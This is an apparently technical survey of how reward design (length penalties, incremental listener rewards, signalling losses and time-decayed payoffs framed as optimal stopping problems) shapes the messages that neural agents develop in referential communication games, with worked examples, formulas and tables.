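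For 40 symbols, that threshold is 3.66. Chaabouni and colleagues shortened their agents' messages with a length penalty of only 0.5, so the number of long messages cannot be the whole explanation. Ueda and Taniguchi present their account as an addition to the earlier one, and expect that both the agents' biases and the implicit assumption about messages contribute.

### When the cost is too high

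A length penalty can also make some inputs not worth naming. In the same seven-input example, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Every symbol except the end symbol carries a penalty. The last two columns show the net reward for a correct answer.

| Frequency rank | Message before the end symbol | Length | Cost of 0.2 per symbol | Cost of 0.6 per symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
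| 1 | none | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2–3 | X, Y | 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 4–7 | XX, XY, YX, YY | 3 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

With a cost of 0.6, a message of length 3 costs 1.2, which is more than the reward for a correct answer. For the four rarest inputs, the speaker does better to send only the end symbol. The listener then guesses the most frequent input and is wrong, but a reward of 0 is better than −0.2. The agents fail on four of the seven inputs but still win 71% of rounds because those four are rare. Accuracy with every input counted equally is only 43%, so comparing the two figures would reveal the problem.

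The four inputs no longer get their own messages because the speaker already uses the short ones for more frequent inputs. If the length penalty rises above 1, the second and third inputs no longer get their own messages either, and the speaker sends the same message in every round.

The choice between these rewards and log-probability rewards matters a lot here. If the listener is scored on the log-probability of the right input, using the bare end symbol for the four rarest inputs lowers the reward by 0.86 per round on average. Giving them their own messages lowers it by only 0.35, so all seven inputs are still worth naming at the same penalty of 0.6 per symbol. A listener that gives a rare input a very low probability takes a large loss when that input comes up, which discourages the speaker from leaving it without its own message.

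### Charging for hesitation

In *Internal and external pressures on language emergence* (2020), Rodríguez Luna, Hupkes and colleagues also tried to model least effort, using an extra loss. Their agents played a discrimination game with four candidate images, each showing one object with a shape, colour, size and position, for 162 distinct combinations. With the extra loss, the average message fell from 11.0 symbols to 6.1, the number of symbols in use fell from about 21 to 13, and accuracy fell from 99% to 98%.

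Their loss doesn't charge a fixed amount per symbol. At each step it takes the probability of the speaker's most likely next symbol and adds the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_v = \sum_t -\log \max_w p_t(w)$$

The researchers multiplied this penalty by 0.1 and added it to the main loss. The penalty is zero for a speaker that is certain of every symbol, however long its message. Before the multiplication, ten symbols each chosen with 99% confidence give a penalty of 0.10, while two symbols each chosen with 50% confidence give 1.39. The penalty shortens messages indirectly, because each additional symbol is another chance to be uncertain.

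The game was also much easier than identifying one input out of 1,000, because an ambiguous message is often enough to distinguish the target from three random images. If the messages gave only the object's position on the three-by-three grid, the listener would still win about 85% of rounds.

The shorter messages lost some information about colour and size, though this hardly shows in game accuracy. Rodríguez Luna and colleagues trained classifiers to recover each property of the object from the message. The classifiers recovered position almost as well as before, but their accuracy fell from 84% to 45% for colour (chance is 33%) and from 86% to 60% for size (chance is 50%). The agents still won 98% of rounds, which they could not have done from position alone, so the messages must have carried more information than these classifiers could recover.

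With the loss, the correlation between object similarity and message similarity also fell from 0.31 to 0.20, and it fell in all three variants of the game too. On combinations of shape and colour left out of training, the agents' accuracy in the basic game was 60% without the loss and 40% with it. This result was less consistent across the variants. Accuracy fell from 71% to 33% in one but rose slightly in the other two. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and the researchers say they do not understand the interaction.

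Ueda and Taniguchi also penalize improbable symbols, but they take the probabilities from the listener, which learns to predict the speaker's next symbol. The harder a message's symbols are to predict, the larger the penalty. In games with 4,096 objects, this produced codes with more natural word-like segments. For example, objects with more attributes had messages with more segments, which did not happen with the usual objective. Frequent objects also tended to have shorter messages when the alphabet was moderate in size.

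### Charging from the first step

A length penalty can do the most damage at the start of training, because it lowers the agents' reward before they have a code that raises it. Suppose the penalty in the seven-input game is a modest 0.2 per symbol. A perfect code would earn 0.82 per round. But an untrained listener names the right input about one time in seven whatever the message is, so at first the bare end symbol earns 0.14 on average, a message with one ordinary symbol earns −0.06, and a message with two earns −0.26. REINFORCE therefore makes the bare end symbol more likely for every input.

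If this continues, the speaker sends the same message in every round. The listener learns to name the most frequent input and is right 39% of the time. It no longer receives X or Y, so it cannot learn to interpret them. The speaker would gain by sending X for the second input only if the listener then chose that input more than 20% of the time. Cope and McBurney's speakers faced the same obstacle when another action earned them more reward than signalling.

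One remedy is to delay the cost. Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020) found that agents succeeded only after their messages had grown long, so *LazImpa* applies its length cost only once accuracy is high. Ueda and Taniguchi start with a small weight on their message cost and raise it during training, to keep the speaker from settling on messages that don't depend on the object.

Rodríguez Luna and colleagues applied their loss from the start of training, when the speaker is least certain and the loss is strongest, but their agents still learned to communicate. The easier game and the training method probably both helped. They trained with a smooth approximation instead of REINFORCE, so the speaker could learn directly from the listener's error which symbols to change.

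### Rewarding informative signals and attentive listening

Agents can fail to start communicating even when messages carry no penalty. In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) explain why the babbling equilibrium, in which the speaker sends random messages and the listener ignores them, can be hard to leave. If the listener has one best action without a message, a slight pattern in the speaker's messages won't change that action.

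In the seven-input game with a reward of 1 or 0, the listener's best guess without information is the most frequent input, which is twice as common as the second. If the speaker sends a message X slightly more often for the second input than for the first, the best guess after X is still the first input, and it changes only when X is more than twice as likely for the second input as for the first. Until then, the speaker's improvement does not increase the reward. The usual entropy term makes this worse because it pushes the messages back towards randomness.

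Eccles and colleagues added two auxiliary losses, one for each agent. The speaker's loss encourages what they call positive signalling, meaning different messages in different situations:

$$L_{\text{signal}} = -\lambda\,H(\bar{\pi}) + \mathbb{E}\big[(H(m \mid x) - H_{\text{target}})^2\big]$$

$H(\bar{\pi})$ is the entropy of the speaker's messages over all situations, and it is highest when the speaker uses every message equally often. $H(m \mid x)$ is the entropy of its messages in one situation $x$, which should be lower if the message depends on what the speaker sees. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms. The researchers set a target for $H(m \mid x)$, typically about half the maximum entropy, so that the speaker keeps some randomness in each situation. Pushing $H(m \mid x)$ all the way to zero led to poor solutions.

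The listener's loss encourages positive listening, which means acting differently because of a message:

$$L_{\text{listen}} = -\sum_{a} \big|\pi(a \mid x) - \bar{\pi}(a \mid x')\big|$$

The first term is the probability that the listener takes action $a$ when it has the messages. The second estimates the probability of the same action without them, by running the listener's network with the messages blanked out. The loss is lower when the two probabilities differ more.

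Neither loss specifies what any message should mean. A speaker that signals something irrelevant can still do well on these losses, and so can a listener that reacts to messages in a harmful way. The losses are meant to get one agent to use the channel, so that the other has a reason to use it too.

The researchers tested this with 50 runs per condition. In the first game, each agent saw a different handwritten digit. The speaker sent one of 20 symbols, and the listener had to give the sum of the two digits. A run counted as good if its final reward was above 0.2, since agents can earn about 0.1 without communicating. In the second game, Treasure Hunt, one agent could find treasure in one of four tunnels but couldn't reach it, while the other could reach it but had to search for it. A run of this game counted as good if it beat the best of 50 runs without a communication channel.

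| Extra loss | Good runs, digit sums | Good runs, Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Listening only | 88% | 64% |
| Signalling only | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

In the digit game, the researchers also tracked how much each agent could gain from using the channel. The listener's possible gain rose first with the signalling loss, and the speaker's rose first with the listening loss. This order is good evidence that each loss works by giving the other agent something to learn from.

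The codes were often incomplete. In Treasure Hunt, many speakers reported on only one tunnel and left their partner to search the other three. A more direct incentive, a bonus for influencing the listener, also failed, with none of the 50 digit-game runs succeeding. Eccles and colleagues note that the most influential message for a given listener can be the same whatever digit the speaker sees, so the bonus gives the speaker no incentive to describe its digit.

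These games had no length cost, and the agents sent one symbol at a time. The signalling loss might protect a new code from an early length cost, but it would also work against brevity because it favors using all messages equally often. The shortest code for the seven inputs uses the bare end symbol in 39% of rounds. A designer who combined the signalling loss with a length cost would probably need to reduce the weight of the signalling loss once the agents had a working code.

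## Rewarding the listener for understanding early

A length penalty shortens messages but doesn't control where in a message the information comes. In the basic game, its position doesn't affect the reward, because the listener answers only after reading the end symbol. An incremental reward scores the listener's prediction after every symbol, so the agents get more reward if the first symbols already narrow down the target.

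Rita and colleagues built such a reward into *LazImpa*, which trains an "impatient" listener to predict early and penalizes a "lazy" speaker for longer messages. The resulting messages were about as long as human words.

### Scoring every prediction

Suppose a message has $n$ symbols, including the end symbol, and let $p_k$ be the probability that the listener gives the right target after reading $k$ of them. The ordinary log-probability reward uses only $p_n$. The incremental version in *LazImpa* averages over all positions, which as a loss is

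$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{early}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p_k$$

The listener always reads the message to the end, and its early predictions are not final. A wrong one lowers the reward but doesn't end the round. When Rita and colleagues tested their agents, they counted only the prediction at the end symbol. A listener that chooses when to stop faces a different problem, because answering early means giving up the rest of the message.

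For example, a speaker might identify one of four equally likely targets with two informative symbols that each halve the possibilities. The speaker may also add one filler symbol, which is the same for every target.

| Message | Loss after each symbol | Average |
|---|---|---|
| informative, informative, end | 0.69, 0, 0 | 0.23 |
| filler, informative, informative, end | 1.39, 0.69, 0, 0 | 0.52 |
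| informative, informative, filler, end | 0.69, 0, 0, 0 | 0.17 |

If only the final prediction counted, all three messages would have a loss of zero. The incremental loss more than doubles when the filler comes first, so the speaker has a reason to start with the informative symbols. But the loss is lowest when the filler comes last, because the filler adds another correct prediction to the average. The formula therefore also slightly rewards padding.

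REINFORCE still updates the speaker based on each message as a whole, so the speaker learns to put information first only because messages that do so receive higher rewards. The listener, however, gets feedback at each position.

### A length cost that depends on accuracy

Rita and colleagues used the same game as Chaabouni and colleagues, with the 40-symbol alphabet. Their full loss adds a length cost to the incremental loss:

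$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{early}} + \alpha\,n, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{accuracy}^{45}}{10}$$

Accuracy is the share of inputs that the agents communicate correctly, weighted by frequency. The exponent of 45 keeps the length penalty close to zero until the agents are nearly always right. The penalty per symbol is 0.0009 at 90% accuracy, 0.010 at 95% and 0.064 at 99%, with a maximum of 0.1. For a pair that fails on the 500 rarest inputs, it is only 0.0014, so brevity matters little until the agents have messages for the rare inputs too.

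This schedule avoids penalizing an untrained speaker. The exponent determines when the penalty sets in, and the divisor of 10 caps its size. Rita and colleagues say that other schedules would work as long as the agents communicate successfully before the penalty begins.

The length penalty also falls again if shorter messages start to cause errors. Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef (2021), in *The Effect of Efficient Messaging and Input Variability on Neural-Agent Iterated Language Learning*, show that steady pressure to save effort can eventually make a language unintelligible. Their agents learned a small artificial language from the previous generation and passed it on to the next. At first the language became shorter and stayed intelligible, but later generations received utterances that were shorter and wrong.

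The schedule in *LazImpa* was designed for REINFORCE, which can use any number as a penalty. *ETHER* (2023) adapts it to agents that train through a smooth approximation of discrete symbols. Its length term compares the speaker's output at each position with the end symbol and penalizes the difference, instead of counting symbols.

### Shorter messages with the information in front

Rita and colleagues trained six pairs of agents, and all six reached 99% accuracy. The table compares their messages with those of standard agents, with the 1,000 most frequent words of English, Arabic, Russian and Spanish, and with the shortest possible code. The first column gives every input equal weight.

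| Code | Mean length | Mean length weighted by frequency | Informative symbols per message | Share of symbols that are informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agents | 29.6 | 29.91 | 3.33 | 11% |
| *LazImpa* | 5.49 | 3.78 | 2.67 | 60% |
| Human languages | 5.46 | 3.55 | – | – |
| Shortest possible | 2.96 | 2.29 | 1.96 | 100% |

The weighted mean for *LazImpa* is lower than the unweighted one because frequent inputs had shorter messages, as Zipf's law predicts.

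To find the informative symbols, the researchers replaced one symbol at a time with a random one and gave the listener the altered message. If the listener no longer named the right input, they counted the symbol as informative. They didn't test the end symbol, since the listener needs it to answer. The test measures what a particular listener uses, which may be less than what the message contains. If two symbols carry the same information, the listener may still be right when either one is replaced, in which case the test counts neither as informative.

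The standard agents put all their informative symbols at the end of the message, after about 25 symbols of filler. Without the filler, their messages were shorter than human words and the lengths followed Zipf's law, so the agents had already developed a short code.

In *LazImpa*, the informative symbols came first and filler followed. The listener's prediction became correct after 2.74 symbols on average and stayed correct, so about half of each message added nothing. The informative part was also somewhat longer than necessary, mainly because the agents used some symbols much more often than others. The shortest code with equally uneven symbol use would need 2.50 symbols.

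Galke and Raviv use the initial absence of Zipf's law as perhaps their clearest example of a mismatch between human and machine languages, and they credit pressures like these with removing the mismatch. The law still held well when Rita and colleagues changed the alphabet, with three runs per setting. The close match in length (5.49 against 5.46) is less meaningful because it depends on the settings. The average length fell to 4.36 with a maximum length of 20 instead of 30, and rose to 10.82 with an alphabet of 10 symbols.

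### What each pressure does alone

Rita and colleagues also trained agents with only one of the two changes. With the incremental reward and no length cost, messages grew to about 20 symbols and stayed there. Information moved to the front of the messages, much as in *LazImpa*, and frequent inputs had shorter messages than rare ones. The incremental reward alone therefore produced Zipf's law, but not short messages.

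With the length cost and a standard listener, messages stayed close to 30 symbols. This listener relies on the last few symbols, so accuracy drops when the speaker shortens its messages, and that drop switches off the cost. The agents never got past exploring long messages and ended up almost the same as standard agents.

That failure depends on the penalty schedule. With a fixed penalty of 0.5 per symbol, Chaabouni and colleagues had obtained much shorter messages and a partial Zipf pattern with a standard listener, although fewer of their runs succeeded. So the claim in *LazImpa* that near-optimal, Zipf-like codes emerge only if both agents change is too strong as a general rule. The better argument for changing both is that it produced shorter messages with a much smaller penalty, at most 0.1 per symbol, and that every run succeeded. Training was also steadier. The squared deviations of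 accuracy from a smoothed curve were about a tenth as large with the incremental reward as without it.

Rita and colleagues leave open why some filler remains at the end of the messages. Part of the reason may be that the incremental loss is averaged over the message. Suppose the losses over a four-symbol message add up to 2. Adding a filler symbol at the end lowers the average from 0.50 to 0.40, a reduction equal to the highest possible length penalty per symbol. A second filler symbol lowers the average by another 0.067, still slightly more than the penalty per symbol at 99% accuracy, and a third lowers it by less than that penalty. Padding would then reduce the total loss up to a length of about six symbols.

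Without a length penalty, padding always lowers the average loss a little, but the benefit soon becomes tiny. Once a message has 20 symbols, another filler lowers the loss by less than 0.005. Summing the losses instead of averaging them would remove this benefit, since a correct prediction after a filler would add nearly zero to the total. The sum would still penalize filler at the start.

### Giving later predictions more weight

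The average in *LazImpa* gives the prediction after the first symbol as much weight as the final one. This is a demanding standard if the target has many parts, because one symbol can't describe them all. Elberg, del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations*, chose to give later predictions more weight. In their game the target is a picture, and the listener tries to rebuild it after each symbol. They call the method progressive decoding, and its loss is

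$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} \lambda^i\,e_i$$

$C$ is the fixed message length, and $e_i$ is the mean squared error of the picture the listener produces after $i$ symbols. With $\lambda = 1$, every picture has equal weight. As $\lambda$ grows, the final picture accounts for more of the loss, until the game is practically the same as the basic one. With ten symbols and $\lambda = 1.5$, the final picture has 34% of the weight and the first has 0.9%, compared with 10% each when $\lambda = 1$.

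Elberg and colleagues got the best results with $\lambda$ at about 1.5. As they raised it towards that value, the final pictures became more accurate and the listener needed fewer symbols to produce a good one. Raising it further made both results worse. The extra weight makes the finished picture matter more while still rewarding earlier progress.

Giving early pictures less weight made the listener need fewer symbols, probably because of the measure used. It counts the symbols needed to bring the error below a fixed threshold, and a slightly better rough picture after one or two symbols doesn't reach that threshold. With equal weights, training may focus too much on improving these rough pictures.

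Elberg and colleagues tested progressive decoding on two sets of computer-generated images, with ten runs each. The number of symbols needed fell from 10.0 to 7.5 for coloured shapes in a room and from 9.3 to 6.6 for a robot arm handling objects. The final error rose from 0.212 to 0.238 for the shapes and stayed at 0.015 for the robot arm. The correlation between the similarity of objects and the similarity of their messages rose from 0.244 to 0.270 for the shapes but hardly changed for the robot arm.

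These comparisons may exaggerate how much the messages themselves changed. The baseline listener was not trained on partial messages, so it would probably rebuild a picture badly from the first five symbols even if those symbols contained all the information. A fairer test would freeze both speakers and train new listeners on partial messages from each.

Progressive decoding is one part of a larger framework. In another part, a new speaker periodically replaces the old one and learns to send messages from which the old listener produces the same final picture. This stage doesn't score partial messages, and it also pushes the new speaker to make its messages as different from each other as possible. With the full framework, the listener needed 7.0 symbols for the shapes and 9.0 for the robot arm, compared with 6.6 for the robot arm under progressive decoding alone. A later training stage that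 scores only the final result can apparently undo much of what an incremental reward achieved.

### When only the word order can change

An incremental reward can also affect word order when the number of words is fixed. Zhang, Verhoef and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Influencing the Emergence of Dependency Length Minimization in Neural Agent Simulations*, studied dependency length, the distance between grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its subject. When a language allows several orders, people tend to prefer the one that keeps these distances short.

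The agents in this study first learned a small artificial language from examples instead of inventing one. They then used it in a reconstruction game, where REINFORCE could change what the speaker had learned. The listener had to recover the action, the subject, the object and a three-word phrase about the subject. There were two languages, one with the verb first and one with the verb last. In both, half of the examples had short dependencies and half had long ones. The following sentences all mean that Tom, who is by a frozen river, chases Jerry.

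| Language | Sentence | Total distance from the verb to the two names |
|---|---|---|
| Verb first | chase Jerry Tom by frozen river | 3 |
| Verb first | chase Tom by frozen river Jerry | 6 |
| Verb last | frozen river by Tom Jerry chase | 3 |
| Verb last | Jerry frozen river by Tom chase | 6 |

(The names in the actual languages had different forms for subject and object, so the listener could always tell who was chasing whom.)

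With the ordinary reward, which scores only the complete sentence, the agents had no general preference for short dependencies. Speakers of the verb-first language came to use the short-dependency order 89% of the time, but speakers of the verb-last language moved towards the long-dependency order. In both languages, speakers tended to put the shorter noun phrase first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is easier for a network that produces words one at a time, though they didn't examine the networks' internal states to check.

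In their third experiment, the researchers averaged the listener's reward over every partial sentence, as in *LazImpa*. They trained 40 pairs per condition and compared them with pairs that used the same networks and settings but received the ordinary reward. After 60 epochs of communication, the incremental reward had raised the share of short-dependency sentences by 35 percentage points in the verb-first language (95% interval 32.6 to 37.5) and by 48 points in the verb-last language (47.5 to 49.3). Hiding a tenth of the words from the listener did not consistently change these results.

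So word order did change, and in the verb-last language it moved opposite to the earlier drift. But the experiment doesn't show that an incremental reward can reverse an established preference for long dependencies. A gain of 48 points means the comparison agents used short dependencies at most about 52% of the time. If the gain brought the share close to 100%, as the paper implies, the comparison agents were still near the even split they had learned from. Their learning rate during communication was a tenth of that in the earlier experiment, which may be why they had not drifted.

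The incremental reward was also hard to train with. Accuracy fell at the start of communication before it recovered, and the researchers had to use larger networks and the lower learning rate. Communication was reliable only with simple recurrent networks, and only when the descriptive phrase always belonged to the same role. Attempts with gated recurrent units, which have better control over their memory, failed, as did attempts with sentences in which either name could have the phrase.

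The change in the verb-last language is clearer than the reason for it. The languages had ten verbs and ten names, but only four prepositions, three adjectives and three nouns for places or things. A name or verb therefore gives the listener more information than a word in the descriptive phrase, so an incremental reward should favour hearing the names early. If every option is equally likely and the listener makes full use of each word as it arrives, the average loss in the verb-first language is 3.5 for the short-dependency order and 4.0 for the long-dependency order. In the verb-last language, it is 5.2 for the short order and 4.7 for the long one, so the reward should have favoured long dependencies there.

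Zhang and colleagues offer a different explanation, which is that keeping the verb close to its subject and object reduces temporary ambiguity for the listener. Their listeners had first learned from complete sentences, so they were far from ideal at interpreting partial ones. The speakers may have adapted to what these particular listeners could predict partway through a sentence rather than to how much information each word carried.

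## Paying less for late correct answers

The impatient listener in *LazImpa* predicted the target after every symbol, but it could not end the round. A designer can also let the listener choose when to answer. After each symbol, it either commits to an answer or waits for more of the message and accepts a lower payoff. This is an optimal stopping problem, which *Optimal Stopping and Applications* defines as choosing when to take a given action to get the best expected result as random observations arrive one by one.

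### Ways to charge for time

A geometric decay multiplies the reward by a constant $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 at every step. *Emergent Graphical Conventions in a Visual Communication Game* (Qiu, Xie and colleagues, 2021) uses one in a game where the speaker draws instead of writing. The pair receives $\gamma^t$ if the listener picks the right image at step $t$, $-\gamma^t$ if it picks a wrong one, and nothing if it waits.

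A linear decay lowers the reward by the same amount at every step. In *Learning Communication Policies for Different Follower Behaviors in a Collaborative Reference Game*, Sadler, Hakimov and Schlangen (2024) start from $1 - 0.9\,T/T_{\max}$, where $T$ is the step on which the round ends and $T_{\max}$ is 30. This term falls by 0.03 per step, from 1 to 0.1. They average it with a similar term for the speaker's effort, then add 1 if the listener took the right puzzle piece and subtract 1 if it took a wrong piece or none. As the formula is written, the pair gets the time term whichever piece the listener takes. Each step of delay therefore lowers the reward by 0.015 for right and wrong answers alike, so the decay works as a fixed penalty per step. The penalty is small, since 30 steps of delay lower the reward by 0.45, while taking a wrong piece instead of the right one lowers it by 2.

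*Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (2025) uses an explicit fixed penalty. A speaker names a goal on a grid, and the team loses 1 point for every step until the listener gets there and gains 1 on arrival. The listener can't end the round with a guess, so the penalty only encourages it to take the shortest route. The same penalty would ruin a game in which the listener can guess, because reading one symbol would lose the team as much as a right answer earns.

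Finally, a designer can set a fixed or random deadline. A correct answer earns the full reward until the deadline, and after that the listener gets no reward or a penalty.

Many designers penalize late answers without deciding to. Reinforcement learning usually maximizes a discounted sum of rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, as Qiu and colleagues do. If the only reward comes with the answer, a discount factor below 1 shrinks that reward geometrically over time. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 for a right answer shrinks to 0.90 at step 10 and 0.74 at step 30, provided the training software counts each symbol as a time step. If the designer also decays the reward itself, the two factors multiply, so 0.95 and 0.85 combine to about 0.81.

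A geometric decay is also equivalent to one kind of random deadline. Suppose each step has a 15% chance of ending the round with no payoff. A listener that plans to answer at step $t$ gets to answer with probability $0.85^t$, so on average it earns exactly what it would under a decay of 0.85.

### Answer now or wait

This example uses made-up numbers. A listener choosing between two candidates has read nothing at step 0, so its confidence in its best guess is 0.50. It reads one symbol at each later step, and its confidence rises to 0.80, 0.95 and then 0.99. We assume that these probabilities are accurate and that only correct answers earn a payoff. The table shows the expected payoff for answering at each step.

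| Step | Confidence | Decay of 0.85 | Decay of 0.6 | Linear, 0.03 per step | Fixed cost of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 | **0.500** | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.680 | 0.480 | 0.776 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.95 | **0.686** | 0.342 | 0.893 | **0.750** |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.608 | 0.214 | **0.901** | 0.690 |

With a decay of 0.85, the listener should answer at step 2, when it is right 95% of the time. With a decay of 0.6, it should guess before reading any symbols and be right half the time. The linear decay is slow enough that the listener should read all three symbols.

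Waiting for the next symbol raises the expected reward if confidence grows by a larger factor than the reward shrinks. Waiting for confidence to rise from 0.50 to 0.80 requires a decay factor above 0.625, from 0.80 to 0.95 a factor above 0.842, and from 0.95 to 0.99 a factor above 0.960. Lowering the decay factor from 0.85 to 0.84 would therefore move the best time to answer from step 2 to step 1, and accuracy would fall from 95% to 80%. Near such a threshold, the two steps give almost the same expected reward (0.686 and 0.680 at a factor of 0.85), so agents that learn from noisy rewards could easily settle on answering at either step.

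Comparing each step only with the next one works here because each symbol adds less than the one before. It can fail in general. If confidence went 0.50, 0.50, 1.00, the first symbol would look like a waste of time, yet with a decay of 0.85 waiting for both earns 0.72. The general stopping rule therefore takes into account everything the listener might still do:

$$V_t(b) = \max\big\{\,g_t(b),\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(b') \mid b\big]\,\big\}$$

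Here $b$ is the set of probabilities the listener currently gives the candidates, and $b'$ is the same set after the next symbol. $g_t(b)$ is the expected payoff for giving the best answer now, and $V_t(b)$ is the expected payoff if the listener makes the best choice now and at every later step. The listener has to answer at the last step, so $V_T = g_T$, and we can compute the earlier values by working backwards. The listener answers as soon as the first term is at least as large as the second.

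With a geometric decay, it is easier to measure every payoff from the current step. This gives $V(b) = \max\{p,\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(b')]\}$, where $p$ is the confidence in the best answer. In the example with $\gamma = 0.85$, the listener answers at step 2 because answering is worth 0.95 and waiting is worth 0.85 × 0.99 = 0.84. It waits at step 1, where answering is worth 0.80 and waiting is worth 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.81, and at step 0, where answering is worth 0.50 and waiting is worth 0.85 × 0.81 = 0.69.

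Qiu and colleagues train their agents with a variant of this recursion. Their listener is still learning and chooses at random according to its current probabilities, so they average over its possible choices instead of taking the maximum. A separate network learns to estimate the value of continuing.

The example also assumes that the listener is equally confident about every message. In practice, some messages become clear sooner than others, so a listener can do better by choosing when to answer each one. Suppose the 0.80 at step 1 is an average of two equally common cases, one with confidence 1.0 and one with 0.6, and that a second symbol raises the 0.6 to 0.9. A listener with a decay of 0.85 should answer the clear messages at step 1 and wait for another symbol on the others. It is right 95% of the time, the same as a listener that always answers at step 2, but its average reward is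 0.75 rather than 0.69.

### Wald's sequential test

During the Second World War, statisticians worked on a version of this problem when they asked how many observations to collect before deciding between two hypotheses. QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald’s Problem* recounts that Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis encountered the question at the US government's Statistical Research Group, and that Abraham Wald solved it.

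Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, based sequential analysis on a procedure in which the number of observations depends on the data. After each observation, the observer calculates the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the data so far are under one hypothesis than under the other. The observer stops when the ratio rises above an upper limit or falls below a lower one, and accepts the favoured hypothesis. If the two hypotheses are equally likely at the start, a ratio of 19 to 1 corresponds to a confidence of 95%. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

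Once errors and observations carry penalties, Wald's limits give a listener a rule for when to stop observing. In QuantEcon's example, the penalty is 25 for a wrong decision and 1.25 for each observation. The best rule is to keep observing while the probability of the first hypothesis is between 0.256 and 0.794. In 500 simulated cases, all with the second hypothesis true, this rule took 2.82 observations on average and led to the right decision 80% of the time. When QuantEcon doubled the penalty for each observation, the decision-maker made fewer observations and was right less often.

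An observation that adds 12.5 or more to the loss is never worth making, because a guess at even odds has an expected loss of only 12.5. For a listener who chooses between two candidates and earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the corresponding limit is a penalty of 0.5 per symbol.

The two limits stay the same however many observations have come in, because each new observation reduces the payoff by the same amount and, at a given level of confidence, is expected to be equally informative. The limits also stay constant under geometric decay, since the recursion for $V(b)$ above doesn't contain $t$. They change when the payoff for right answers decays linearly. Losing 0.03 takes away 3% of the payoff at the first step but 7.5% once the payoff has fallen to 0.4, so a listener should settle for less confidence as the round goes on.

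The constant limits also depend on Wald's assumption that observations are independent draws from one distribution. Referential games violate this assumption because the speaker chooses its symbols and eventually runs out of useful ones. Unless wrong answers carry a penalty, a listener that has read the last informative symbol should answer whatever its confidence, because waiting can only reduce the payoff.

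### Thresholds that fall with time

A deadline gives the listener another reason to answer with less certainty. In *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, Frazier and Yu assign a penalty of 1 for a wrong decision, $c$ for each unit of time, and $d$ for missing the deadline. The observer knows how the deadline is distributed but not when it will come. For a large class of deadlines, they prove that the range of probabilities in which it is best to wait can only shrink over time and eventually disappears.

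Their proof depends on the total penalty for waiting. One more step incurs a penalty of $c$ and also brings the observer closer to the deadline, and this second penalty tends to rise. Just before a fixed deadline, the observer should always answer, because even a poor guess is better than being cut off. The exception is a deadline equivalent to geometric decay, where the chance of being cut off is the same at every step, so the threshold stays constant.

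The result requires $d$ to be at least 0.5, the expected penalty for a blind guess between two hypotheses. If the penalty for missing the deadline is smaller than that, an uncertain observer may prefer to let the deadline pass. Frazier and Yu note that the range in which it waits can then widen as the deadline approaches.

In *Grab It Before It's Gone* (2025), an observer uses a noisy signal to infer which of two values a reward has. The time at which the reward disappears depends on its value, so by Bayes's rule, the fact that it is still available is evidence about that value. A referential game could accidentally have the same feature if rounds with certain targets tended to end early, because a listener could then learn something about the target from the elapsed time alone.

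Thresholds can also fall without a deadline. Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues (2017), in *Time-varying decision boundaries*, studied a decision-maker who isn't penalized for making observations but wants the highest reward per unit of time over many decisions. Some decisions were easy and others hard, and the decision-maker didn't know which were which. If the hard decisions are nearly impossible, a long wait without a clear result suggests that the current decision is hard, so it is better to guess and move on. When the observations for some decisions contain no information, the best threshold has to fall to zero. With a mixture of easy and moderately difficult decisions, it stays level or rises.

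This matters for emergent languages because early in training many messages carry no information. If a listener has read several symbols without narrowing down the candidates, the rest probably won't help either. The listener might need a different rule later, when all the speaker's messages are at least moderately clear.

People seem to behave somewhat like this. *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making* found that people required less evidence as a trial went on, and that this requirement fell faster when delays were penalized more heavily. Malhotra and colleagues describe the wider evidence from people and other primates as mixed, and suggest that differences in difficulty and payoffs between experiments may explain this. Trained networks can also learn falling thresholds. The agent in *Signal neutrality, scalar property, and collapsing boundaries* did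 so under limited decision time by adding up a constant input, which let it track elapsed time separately from the evidence.

If a listener's confidence when it answers is lower at later steps, that doesn't necessarily mean its rule for when to answer changes with time. *Degenerate boundaries for multiple-alternative decisions* shows that with more than two candidates, the best rule depends on the probabilities of all the candidates, so the confidence needed for the leading one can vary, and average confidence may differ between early and late answers.

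### When the penalty for a wrong answer shrinks too

Without a time penalty, paying 1 and −1 gives a listener that has to answer the same incentives as paying 1 and 0. With a geometric decay, this is no longer true. If $R$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the symmetric version pays

$$\gamma^t(2R-1) = 2\gamma^t R - \gamma^t.$$

The first term is twice the ordinary decayed reward. The second is a penalty for answering that shrinks the longer the listener waits. Qiu and colleagues describe the effect as an implicit penalty for late correct answers and an implicit reward for late wrong ones.

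In the worked example with a decay of 0.6, the listener guessed immediately when it was rewarded for correct answers but not penalized for wrong ones. The next table adds two kinds of penalty for wrong answers, one that shrinks with the reward and one that stays at 1.

| Step | Confidence | No penalty | Shrinking penalty | Constant penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | **0.500** | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.480 | **0.360** | 0.280 |
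| 2 | 0.95 | 0.342 | 0.324 | **0.292** |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.214 | 0.212 | 0.204 |

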